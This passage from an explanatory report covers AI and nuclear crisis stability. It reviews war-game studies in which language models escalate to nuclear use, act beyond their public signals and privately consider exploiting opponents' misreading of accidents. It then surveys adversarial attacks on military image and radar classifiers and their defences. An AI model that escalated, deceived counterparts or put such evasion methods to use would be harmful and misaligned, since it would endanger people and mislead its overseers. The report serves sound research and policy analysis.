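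No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the runs in any scenario, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the models with safety training. Its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario without an incident. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base.

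The average score can be misleading. In the scenario without an incident, Llama-2-Chat had a lower average than GPT-4 even though it sometimes launched nuclear attacks and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and its many small escalations added more to its score than a few catastrophic ones added to Llama-2-Chat's. Rare catastrophic actions are the main concern for nuclear forces, and ten runs are far too few to measure how rare they are.

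Runs that began identically could also develop very differently. In some, the score jumped by more than 50 per cent in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern that predicted the jumps. Part of the variation was deliberate, because they used a setting that makes a model's output vary at random. Even so, such a model could give different recommendations if asked about the same crisis twice, and an officer who asked only once would not know this.

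Rivera and colleagues call their results an illustrative proof of concept. They gave some nations conflicting aims from the start, and they acknowledge that different instructions could have made the models more or less escalatory. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an existing war-game design. Users who know about the tendency to escalate can therefore at least partly control it.

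### A tournament between three newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had much larger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

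Each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Neither could see the other's choices before making its own. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne assigned each one a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

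The side that took the more escalatory action in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A lead of five points ended the game in a knockout. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

Payne was struck that no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when it was losing. The most peaceful action they chose, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 per cent of actions. The scoring is a simpler explanation than the models' character. Under these rules, a side that made a concession widened the gap and lost territory, and its only benefit was somewhat lighter military losses. The models could not see the numbers, but they could see the territorial balance after every turn. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would advise a government that could gain something by compromising.

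### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

According to press headlines, the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's paper gives that figure in one passage as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In another passage, it is the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or more on the scale.

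The headlines therefore have a basis in the paper, but the 95 per cent figure may also somewhat overstate the share of games with an actual nuclear strike. The action at 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, and those at 575 and 725 are larger strikes, but those at 850 and 950 are a threat against major cities and a final warning. A game in which a model went straight to such a threat would count as "tactical use" even if nobody had fired a weapon at the enemy. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat without the nuclear threshold having been crossed.

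The 95 per cent figure represents 20 of the 21 games. The exception at the 450 level was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses, no deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses, with deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
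| Reached strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The wins and losses exclude games in which a model played against itself. The last row of percentages represents three cases, and only Gemini's was a deliberate choice. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower action and the simulation randomly raised it to imitate an accident.

All three models treated strategic nuclear war as a much more serious step than a limited strike. Payne concludes that they drew the line that must not be crossed far higher than human strategists traditionally have. But no people played his game, so nobody knows how often human players would have crossed the lower line under the same rules.

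### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two groups. Its median peak of escalation was 175 (the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons) without a deadline and 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) with one. It used or threatened nuclear weapons at the 450 level or above in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

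The written reasoning from a game over mineral rights suggests why. Restraint kept options open while turns remained, but on the fifteenth and last turn GPT-5.2 was behind. Its reasoning was that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne suggests that the model's safety training set a high threshold for escalation but did not rule it out, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with and without deadlines used different stories. Some of the deadline scenarios openly pushed players towards using nuclear weapons. One described an enemy preparing a nuclear attack and included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". A cleaner test would run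 the same story twice and change only the deadline.

The models responded differently to that scenario, in which intelligence agencies had high confidence that an attack was imminent. The background briefing for one of the two states contradicted this, describing its intelligence as having only moderate confidence and significant gaps. In its game against Gemini, Claude noted the weaker rating in its reasoning, warned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was meant to prevent, and opened by returning to pre-crisis positions. Officers used a contradiction in much the same way during the false alarm of June 1980. In a different game of the same scenario, Gemini treated the closing window as a reason to strike and launched a full strategic attack on the fourth turn.

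A missile warning imposes a deadline. If a government tested a model on crises with no deadline and found it cautious, the government would still know little about how the model would behave in the 15 to 25 minutes after a warning. An adversary might also try to fake a deadline, for instance with a false ultimatum, to change the model's advice to its opponent.

### Why the pairing matters

The same scenario ended very differently when different models played it. In a crisis that tested a state's credibility with its allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 and finished in 16 turns, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19 turns, and GPT-5.2 playing against itself never exceeded 125. Each result comes from a single game, so chance may account for some of the difference.

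Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against copies of itself would have concluded that it kept crises under control. In its three games against Claude without a deadline, it still held back, and it lost all three as Claude escalated. Raushenbakh described this problem for computerised forces, whose stability depends on how both sides react.

Models also misjudged each other based on past behaviour. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to a knockout victory on turn 11. In its reasoning, it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and it forecast that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won the game. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing just before GPT-5.2 escalated far beyond what Gemini had forecast.

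On average, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. An 85-point error is less than one step near the top of the scale, but near the bottom it is the difference between a diplomatic protest and a full conventional assault. GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to understate how far opponents would go, and 11 per cent of them were too low by 200 points or more.

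Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went beyond what it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust the signals early in a crisis would be misled later, when the stakes were higher.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten models would form 55 pairings, counting each model against itself, and running each pairing once through Payne's seven scenarios would take 385 games. A government also could not run most of the relevant tests, because it would not know which model a rival was using, how the rival had instructed it or when the rival had last updated it.

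It is uncertain how long such differences between models last. In an earlier tournament of repeated games of cooperation and betrayal, run by Payne and a colleague, older Google models were ruthless, while OpenAI's cooperated even when this put them at a disadvantage. Payne sees striking parallels with his nuclear games. Yet in Rivera and colleagues' simulation, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were near opposite ends of the range for violence. Payne also expected newer versions, which might behave differently, to soon replace the models he tested.

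### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. That model was told that the change was unintended, but its opponent was shown only the resulting action.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. Their frequency follows from the games' rules and is not evidence of how often accidents would happen in real forces. Ten nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident about 40 per cent of the time if each action carried a 5 per cent chance, and about 80 per cent of the time if each carried a 15 per cent chance.

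Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, and they could make public statements, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. In their private reasoning, they sometimes discussed how to exploit the opponent's mistaken belief that it was deliberate. Opponents treated accidents as evidence of aggression or bad faith. Bracken feared a similar pattern among human commanders, who he thought would assume that strange events in a crisis were connected.

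Escalation rarely made the other side back down. After nuclear-level actions of any kind, opponents de-escalated on the next turn about 25 per cent of the time. After actions at 450 or above, they did so 18 per cent of the time according to one part of the paper and 14 per cent according to another, which uses a much smaller count. An accidental step would therefore usually have drawn an equal or stronger response.

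GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. In one game it had chosen the final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described in its reasoning as controlled and limited to military targets. Real accidents need not follow Payne's rule of one to three steps upwards, but a commander who plans to stop at the last step before disaster is relying on nothing going wrong after the decision.

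### Experts and models in the same crisis

The simulations by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares human players with an earlier generation of models. Its 214 participants had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic security research, and were divided into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a fictional confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among a Chinese maritime militia, and had to plan what to do next.

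Lamparth and colleagues gave the same materials to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated a whole team of six players, including their discussion, in 80 games for each version of the set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. By this count, which gives every action equal weight, the oldest model came closest to the experts. But it was also more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

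The president instructed the teams to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order of priority. With these instructions in the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often than without them, and the two newer models became less likely to hold fire. The order of priorities may explain this, because shooting first could seem to protect the crews. An official who added a request to avoid escalation might reasonably have expected the opposite effect.

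Lamparth and colleagues also described all the players on some simulated teams as strict pacifists and on others as aggressive sociopaths. This should have affected the teams' choices, but there was no significant difference. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they should debate. The teams chose more aggressive actions when the simulated discussion was longer, although its length should have made little difference.

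The teams of human experts stayed cautious more often than the models. Of the teams that chose de-escalating actions in the first move, 65 per cent took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the human figure runs from 50 to 78 per cent, so the gap between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

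All three models are now old. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce more realistic discussions, but were less optimistic about the unpredictable strategic preferences. More training changes how likely a model is to choose one action over another, but does not guarantee what it will do.

### Whether people follow the advice

In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), players discounted the output of AI decision aids and, according to the institute, had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Many warnings about AI in nuclear command assume the opposite, that officers will trust it too much and act on its bad advice.

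Distrust can also be dangerous. The same study describes a "liar's dividend" for an attacker who corrupts the data an AI system uses. Once leaders know that some of their information may be false, they have reason to doubt all of it, and may freeze or escalate by mistake. The attacker could therefore benefit without fooling the system often. However, the European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* notes that the exercise was not specifically an experiment. Without a comparison group, it cannot show how much the players' distrust depended on the scenario or on how the organisers presented the AI.

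*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested trust in AI on a much larger scale. About 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

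Unfamiliarity with the tools may therefore partly explain the tabletop result. Users might trust the tools more after some exposure, before learning where the tools fail. The Patriot crews of 2003, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, may have been at that stage.

Findings about the general public may not apply to warning officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group was less prone to the bias and had better-calibrated views of AI. The study concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk.

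This is good news for armed forces that provide such training, but it applies only to individual judgement. According to the study, a flawed AI system can also do harm because senior leaders decide to adopt it and build procedures around it. An operator may then follow the machine because the rules require it, and personal scepticism would help little. It is also unclear whether operators who are well calibrated in an experiment would remain so during a real warning, with minutes to decide and a possible nuclear attack.

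### Objections to the simulations

Critics can object that language models recognise war games as games, and so may produce the dramatic moves that fiction and strategic literature have taught them to expect. Rivera and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and not mentioning a simulation, but naming the nations after colours may have revealed that it was one. Payne gave the models roles with personalities, and one leader's description included the words "unpredictable" and "dramatic". Some of the aggressive talk in the games was probably role-play.

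The reply to this objection is that military users also give models hypothetical crises. If a planning staff asks a model how a confrontation might develop, the request resembles a war game, and the model may draw on the same material. The objection is much stronger against using the games to predict what a model would do if it controlled real weapons.

Rules and prompts also influenced the results. Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, and several of his scenarios included warnings that backing down would be disastrous. Rivera and colleagues gave their nations built-in conflicts. The overall amount of nuclear use in these games is therefore very weak evidence of how likely nuclear use would be in a real crisis. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the rules were the same for all of them, so the rules alone cannot explain why Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 behaved differently.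 These comparisons still require some caution, because Payne's models did not play equal numbers of games with and without deadlines. Gemini had ten appearances with a deadline and four without, and Claude had six and eight.

No state is known to be planning to give a chatbot authority to launch nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, but argues that his results matter because armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. The Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in a simulated conflict as early as July 2023, according to a press report cited by Rivera and colleagues. But advising a leader is a different task from playing one. None of these simulations measured whether an escalatory model makes a human leader more likely to escalate, and the studies of trust suggest that the effect would vary with the leader's experience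 of AI.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that war games need AI players because real decisions will involve AI, but that researchers must calibrate those players first. Calibrating the AI players in Payne's game would mean having people play under the same rules. Researchers could also give human teams an AI adviser and feed some teams a false warning. The European Leadership Network wants governments and funders to pay for more experimental games with real people for this reason.

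Such games need many participants to produce precise estimates. The scenario exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and others, enough for only about ten teams of six. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams, and their estimate of how often cautious teams turned aggressive still had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

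## Laboratory attacks on what AI systems perceive

The human and AI players in these games learned about the crisis from written briefings. In a real crisis, much of the information begins as an image or a signal, and software may classify it before anyone looks at it. An adversary who can alter the image, or the object in it, may be able to change the classification.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes the use of such inputs as an evasion attack. Evasion targets a finished system without changing the model, whereas data poisoning interferes with the model's training. The taxonomy also separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. If an attacker shuts a system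 down, its operators will usually notice. Evasion is an attack on integrity, so the system keeps running and produces normal-looking answers that suit the attacker.

### How a small change crosses a decision boundary

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as a number and calculates a score for each possible answer. In the simplest case, it calculates only one score and labels the image "launcher" if the score is above zero and "truck" if the score is below zero. The images that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

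Engineers train a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if any number in the calculation changed slightly. Engineers use the gradient to adjust the model during training. An attacker can keep the model fixed and use the gradient to adjust the image to increase the loss.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

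*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

In this formula *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one, and ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore changes by the same small amount, *ε*, becoming brighter or darker depending on which makes the correct answer less likely.

Tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a classifier because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose, as an invented example, that an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and its score is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier labels the image a launcher if the score is positive and a truck if it is negative. An image of a launcher scores 0.8. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001, but changing every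 pixel by that much, in whichever direction lowers the score, takes it from 0.8 to −0.2, and the label changes to truck. A person would probably see no difference between the two images.

Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model can therefore do well in tests with noisy images and still be easy to mislead on purpose. Real neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes in the input enough like one that the method often works. Later methods take many small steps instead of one and need even smaller changes.

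Physical attacks usually rely on a patch, a small area in which the attacker can use any colours, because nobody can alter a real landscape pixel by pixel. The attacker optimises the pattern on a computer, prints it and puts it on or near the object.

### What the attacker has to know

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters, and can calculate the gradient directly. Researchers study this case because it shows the worst that could happen. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and observe the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

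An attacker who knows little about a system can make up for much of that by querying it. If the system outputs a confidence score, the attacker can make a small change to the input, check whether the score falls, and repeat. Attacks are possible even if the system returns only its final answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead a classifier.

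*ColorFD* (2026) used queries to hide aircraft from three object detectors, programs that locate and name objects in an image. The test set had 100 overhead images containing 407 aircraft. The attack placed four plain-coloured patches on each aircraft and searched for the positions and colours that lowered the detector's confidence most. The detectors missed 1 to 5 per cent of the unaltered aircraft, 3 to 11 per cent when the images contained random noise, and 71 to 95 per cent with the optimised patches. The patches were edited into existing images, so the test did not cover the effects of printing, weather or a camera.

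A rival could hardly send hundreds of test images to a warning centre and see the results, but it might not need to if the centre's software was built from a public model. Keeping the final model secret helps less when anyone can get the one it was built from. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the use of open-source software as one case in which it is realistic to assume that an attacker knows the model fully.

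### Printed patches seen from above

Intelligence analysts use aerial and satellite images to look for missile launchers, bombers and submarines. The published physical tests of attacks on AI perception use ordinary vehicles, and their results differ widely.

Du and colleagues carried out one of the first such tests, with full access to a car detector. They printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for car roofs, and long strips for the ground around a car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They mainly measured the detector's confidence that an object was present, which can fall a long way before the detector misses a car.

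Roof patches edited into images lowered confidence by 71 per cent on a side street and 88 per cent in a car park. Printed patches worked about as well on the street, lowering it by 66 to 80 per cent, but in the car park the reduction ranged from 25 to 79 per cent. The strips were the best digital design for the street, with a reduction of 81 per cent, but in print they lowered confidence by only 57 per cent for one car and 25 per cent for another. An attacker who relied on the digital results would therefore have chosen a design that worked less well in print than the roof patches.

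Patches of random colours also lowered confidence in the edited images, by 22 to 51 per cent. In the physical test, Du and colleagues compared patched cars only with bare ones, so some of the effect may have come from covering part of the roof.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of Du and colleagues' experiment with similar patches. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the cars and makes few false detections. It fell from 56 per cent to between 4 and 11 per cent with optimised patches, and to between 20 and 40 per cent with random ones. Simulated bad weather alone reduced it to 34 per cent. Woo and Lee credit Du and colleagues for their table of printed-patch results, which has the same figures, so the two papers report only one physical experiment.

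Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), most of them at RAND, tested patches under harder conditions in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. In digital tests, their larger patches reduced one detector's average precision from 0.45 to 0.00 and another's from 0.71 to 0.02. They then printed patches about 1.2 metres square, fixed them to a Jeep or laid them along its route in the Mojave Desert, and had a drone follow the Jeep, mostly at about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

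Close-up phone photographs of the same patches still caused many false detections, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. Hartnett and colleagues suspected that the problem was the patches' scale. They had optimised one patch, 160 pixels wide, on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres. At that scale the patch would be 48 metres wide, 40 times as wide as the printed one. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size cancelled its effect.

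The researchers acknowledge that a better-funded attacker might have done better. They tried only one method of attack. For all but one patch, they also left out the random resizing and rotation that can help a pattern keep working in the physical world, though the one patch made with them did no better.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed their decals around physical limits. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce, restricted the decal to a flat panel on the vehicle, and removed detail too fine for the camera. Each pixel in their set-up covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal filled a square about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30 centimetres to the pixel, the same decal would be less than 7 pixels wide, which leaves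 very little room for a pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect in their test with printed decals. But the upper limit on the success rate was 13.3 per cent, above the 12.1 per cent predicted by the simulation, so the test was too small to tell a failed attack from one that worked as well as predicted. They also compared every digital result with the result for another decal of the same size, and found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the roof.

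| Experiment | Height | Result in digital images | Result with printed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 40 and 60 m | Confidence down 71–88% | Confidence down 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly about 120 m | Average precision down from 0.45 to 0.00 and from 0.71 to 0.02 | No effect in any drone frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 5.6 cm of ground per pixel | 12.1% success in simulation | No effect detected; success rate at most 13.3% |

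The digital figures in the table use different measures, so only the change from one column to the next is worth comparing. The one clear physical success came in the test at the closest range. That fits the explanation about lost detail, although the experiments differed in many other ways. A satellite hundreds of kilometres up is much harder to fool than a drone, at least with patches small enough to fit on a vehicle.

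### Radar images and infrared

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works at night and through cloud, so it is useful for finding mobile launchers. It differs from the early-warning radars that track missiles in flight, and attacks on it would mainly affect the intelligence leaders have before a launch.

Printed colours don't work against radar, so researchers have instead used corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong echo. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated an attack with four reflectors that misled a target classifier 69.1 per cent of the time over a continuous range of viewing angles. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, and nobody placed a reflector on a real vehicle. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object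 Detection*, say that existing attacks on radar-image detectors neglected the limits of what an attacker could physically do. Their own design, which weakens part of the returned signal, is meant to be compatible with electronic jamming. They say it has strong potential for physical use, but they don't claim a field result.

An attacker may also be able to fool a radar-image classifier without touching the target. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that a model focused more on the background than on the vehicle. Such a model has partly learned to recognise the surroundings, so altering them may mislead it. It might also fail without any attack if a launcher moved to unfamiliar ground. The model can still seem robust, because changes to the vehicle hardly affect its answer.

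To fool an AI system that uses infrared images, an attacker has to change how much heat a surface appears to give off. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes earlier attacks that used a board of small light bulbs, clothing with patches of insulating material, and surfaces that radiate heat differently at the same temperature. Heat blurs sharp edges and drifts over time, which spoils fine patterns. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes surfaces whose radiation can be changed electrically, so the pattern can adapt to the scene. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) says that existing infrared attacks often need repeated optimisation during use and are not fully universal or robust when the surface bends.

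Most of this infrared work tries to hide pedestrians from nearby cameras. Missile-warning satellites look for rocket exhaust, for which the panels and clothing used in these experiments have no obvious equivalent. The experiments show that neural networks reading infrared data share the weakness of those reading photographs, but not whether anyone could physically alter a rocket's heat signature in the way needed to fool one.

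### Transfer between models

An attacker with no access to a system can train a substitute model, make an adversarial example against the substitute, and try it on the original system. An attack that works on both is said to transfer. Vassilev and colleagues report that models trained for the same task often learn similar decision boundaries, so a change that pushes an input across one model's boundary may also push it across the other's. Some single patterns cause errors when added to most images, and they work on networks of several different designs.

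*ColorFD* gives a concrete reason to expect this. Patches hid an aircraft best in much the same places for all three detectors, around the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage, so the detectors had come to depend on the same parts of the aircraft.

An attack designed for one model does not reliably work on another, though. Du and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that patches made for one version of a popular detector did not transfer well to the next version or to a detector of another design. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising against several models at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack optimised against two detectors and reports that it substantially reduced the performance of others not used in the optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues had full access to one detector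 and one model that labels every pixel, and treated the rest as transfer targets. Their decal never raised the success rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over the same-sized control on any detector, including the one they had full access to, so the result is better evidence of a weak attack than of poor transfer.

Transfer matters most where one model is supposed to check another. Suppose, using invented rates, that two detectors each miss 5 per cent of launchers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same launcher once in 400 cases. But if an attack hides a launcher from the first detector 80 per cent of the time, and half of those successes transfer to the second, both miss it in 40 per cent of cases, or 160 times as often. An attacker could therefore create a common-cause failure that tests on ordinary images would never reveal.

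The same printed pattern could fool programs from two different contractors if both read the same satellite photograph. Dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, gives much better protection. No printed pattern changes both a heat signature and a radar echo. The protection is weaker if one program interprets the data from both sensors.

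### Decoys, jamming and other old methods

Armies have long deceived sensors by building dummy vehicles, hiding real ones under nets, and jamming radars with noise or false echoes. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a serious threat only if it works at least about as well as these cheaper methods. They also doubt the usual assumption behind digital attacks, that the attacker can edit the images the system receives, because an intruder with that access to a military network could probably do something more destructive. They make an exception for images that one service collects and another processes, which someone might alter on the way.

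Criminals also seem to choose inexpensive ways to fool AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial program that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the program was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The people who made them had cropped, masked or blurred images, without calculating any gradients. In the second half of 2020, an identity-checking company recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, other people's pictures and computer-generated faces.

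Another advantage of a good decoy is that it can deceive people as well as software. An analyst who looks at the original photograph will see a patch as a strange coloured panel on the launcher's roof, but may be fooled by a realistic dummy. Human review is therefore a better defence against patches than against decoys.

The distinction is less clear for radar. Corner reflectors and jammers are old tools, and *SAIPAS* and Zhang and colleagues calculate where to place the reflectors or how to shape the interference. An armed force that already has this equipment would need only the calculations. This approach might need fewer reflectors or a weaker, less noticeable signal than ordinary deception, but the simulations do not include a comparison with a conventional decoy.

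### Hiding a real threat and inventing a false one

An attack on a detector can make it miss something real (a false negative) or report something that is not there (a false positive). Human review protects better against false positives. An analyst can check a launcher that the detector has reported, but if software also selects which images analysts see, nobody may ever look at an image in which the detector missed a launcher.

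A state preparing a surprise attack would want to hide its forces, and so might a state that only wants its launchers to survive. In the second case, the deception could make war less likely because the state hiding its launchers would feel less pressure to fire early. But a rival that discovered the deception might react badly, since it would no longer know how many launchers it had missed.

Hiding a whole force is much harder than hiding one vehicle. If each patch works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of hiding every launcher is about 33 per cent for a force of five and about 1 per cent for a force of twenty. The attacker's odds would be better if the same flaw in the model made all the patches succeed or fail together. An attacker might similarly mislead software that removes false missile tracks into discarding a real one.

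An adversary needs to succeed only once to fake an attack, but it would rarely want to, because a rival that believed missiles were on the way might retaliate. The adversary might still want to fake launchers to look stronger in peacetime, or cause minor false alarms to wear down the rival's trust in its equipment. Either tactic could go wrong if a crisis began in the meantime.

A third party could have a stronger motive. A regional enemy of one nuclear state, or a group that wanted two of them to fight, might gain from a false warning that seemed to come from someone else. Such an attacker would have to imitate the right country convincingly and get past every sensor that could contradict the signal, probably with fewer resources than a major power. None of the experiments described here attempted anything similar.

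An adversary could also cause false detections accidentally. In the RAND test, the patch that reduced average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 only reduced average recall, the share of real vehicles the detector finds, from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle, but it also reported many objects that did not exist. If a state used such a patch to hide one launcher, its rival's software might report several.

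### What the defences achieve and cost

Many proposed defences have failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which attacks evaded 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another in which attacks defeated 13 defences. Stopping older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Vassilev and colleagues identify three approaches that have held up better.

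In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples while they train the model and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Stronger attacks make the model more resistant. This training takes more computation, because the engineers have to keep generating new attacks as the model changes, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In a system that processes 10,000 images a day, a loss of one percentage point would mean 100 more errors every day, even though an attack might never come. In early warning, some of those errors could be false alarms.

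Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and reports the answer that the model gives most often. A small deliberate change then cannot shift the overall vote very far. When there are two possible answers, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that the result is safe against any change smaller than

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

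where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. The attack in the earlier example changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, which has a size of 1.0, so the guarantee would cover it.

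The same guarantee would not cover a typical patch. A patch that changed 500 of those pixels by 0.5 each would have a size of about 11. Noise of *σ* = 0.5 is very strong when brightness runs only from 0 to 1, and it may make images hard for a model to recognise. The guarantee usually applies to only some of the test images, and Vassilev and colleagues list reduced accuracy among the method's drawbacks.

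Formal verification uses logic to prove that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the system's answer. It could provide the assurance that nuclear planners want, but the calculations take a lot of computing power, do not scale well to large networks and support only some kinds of mathematical operation. Like smoothing, it does not cover changes outside the limit. It also cannot prove that the original answer was right.

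Combining different kinds of sensors also makes an attacker's job harder, because the deception has to work in each kind of data at once. Vassilev and colleagues report that some studies found models using several types of data more resistant, while others misled such models by attacking all the types together. The researchers who built the board of light bulbs later extended it to attack infrared and visible-light detectors simultaneously. Extra sensors also cost money, and officers have to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. Letting either of two sensors raise an alarm makes it harder to hide something but easier to cause a false alarm than requiring both to agree.

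## Laboratory attacks on training data and instructions

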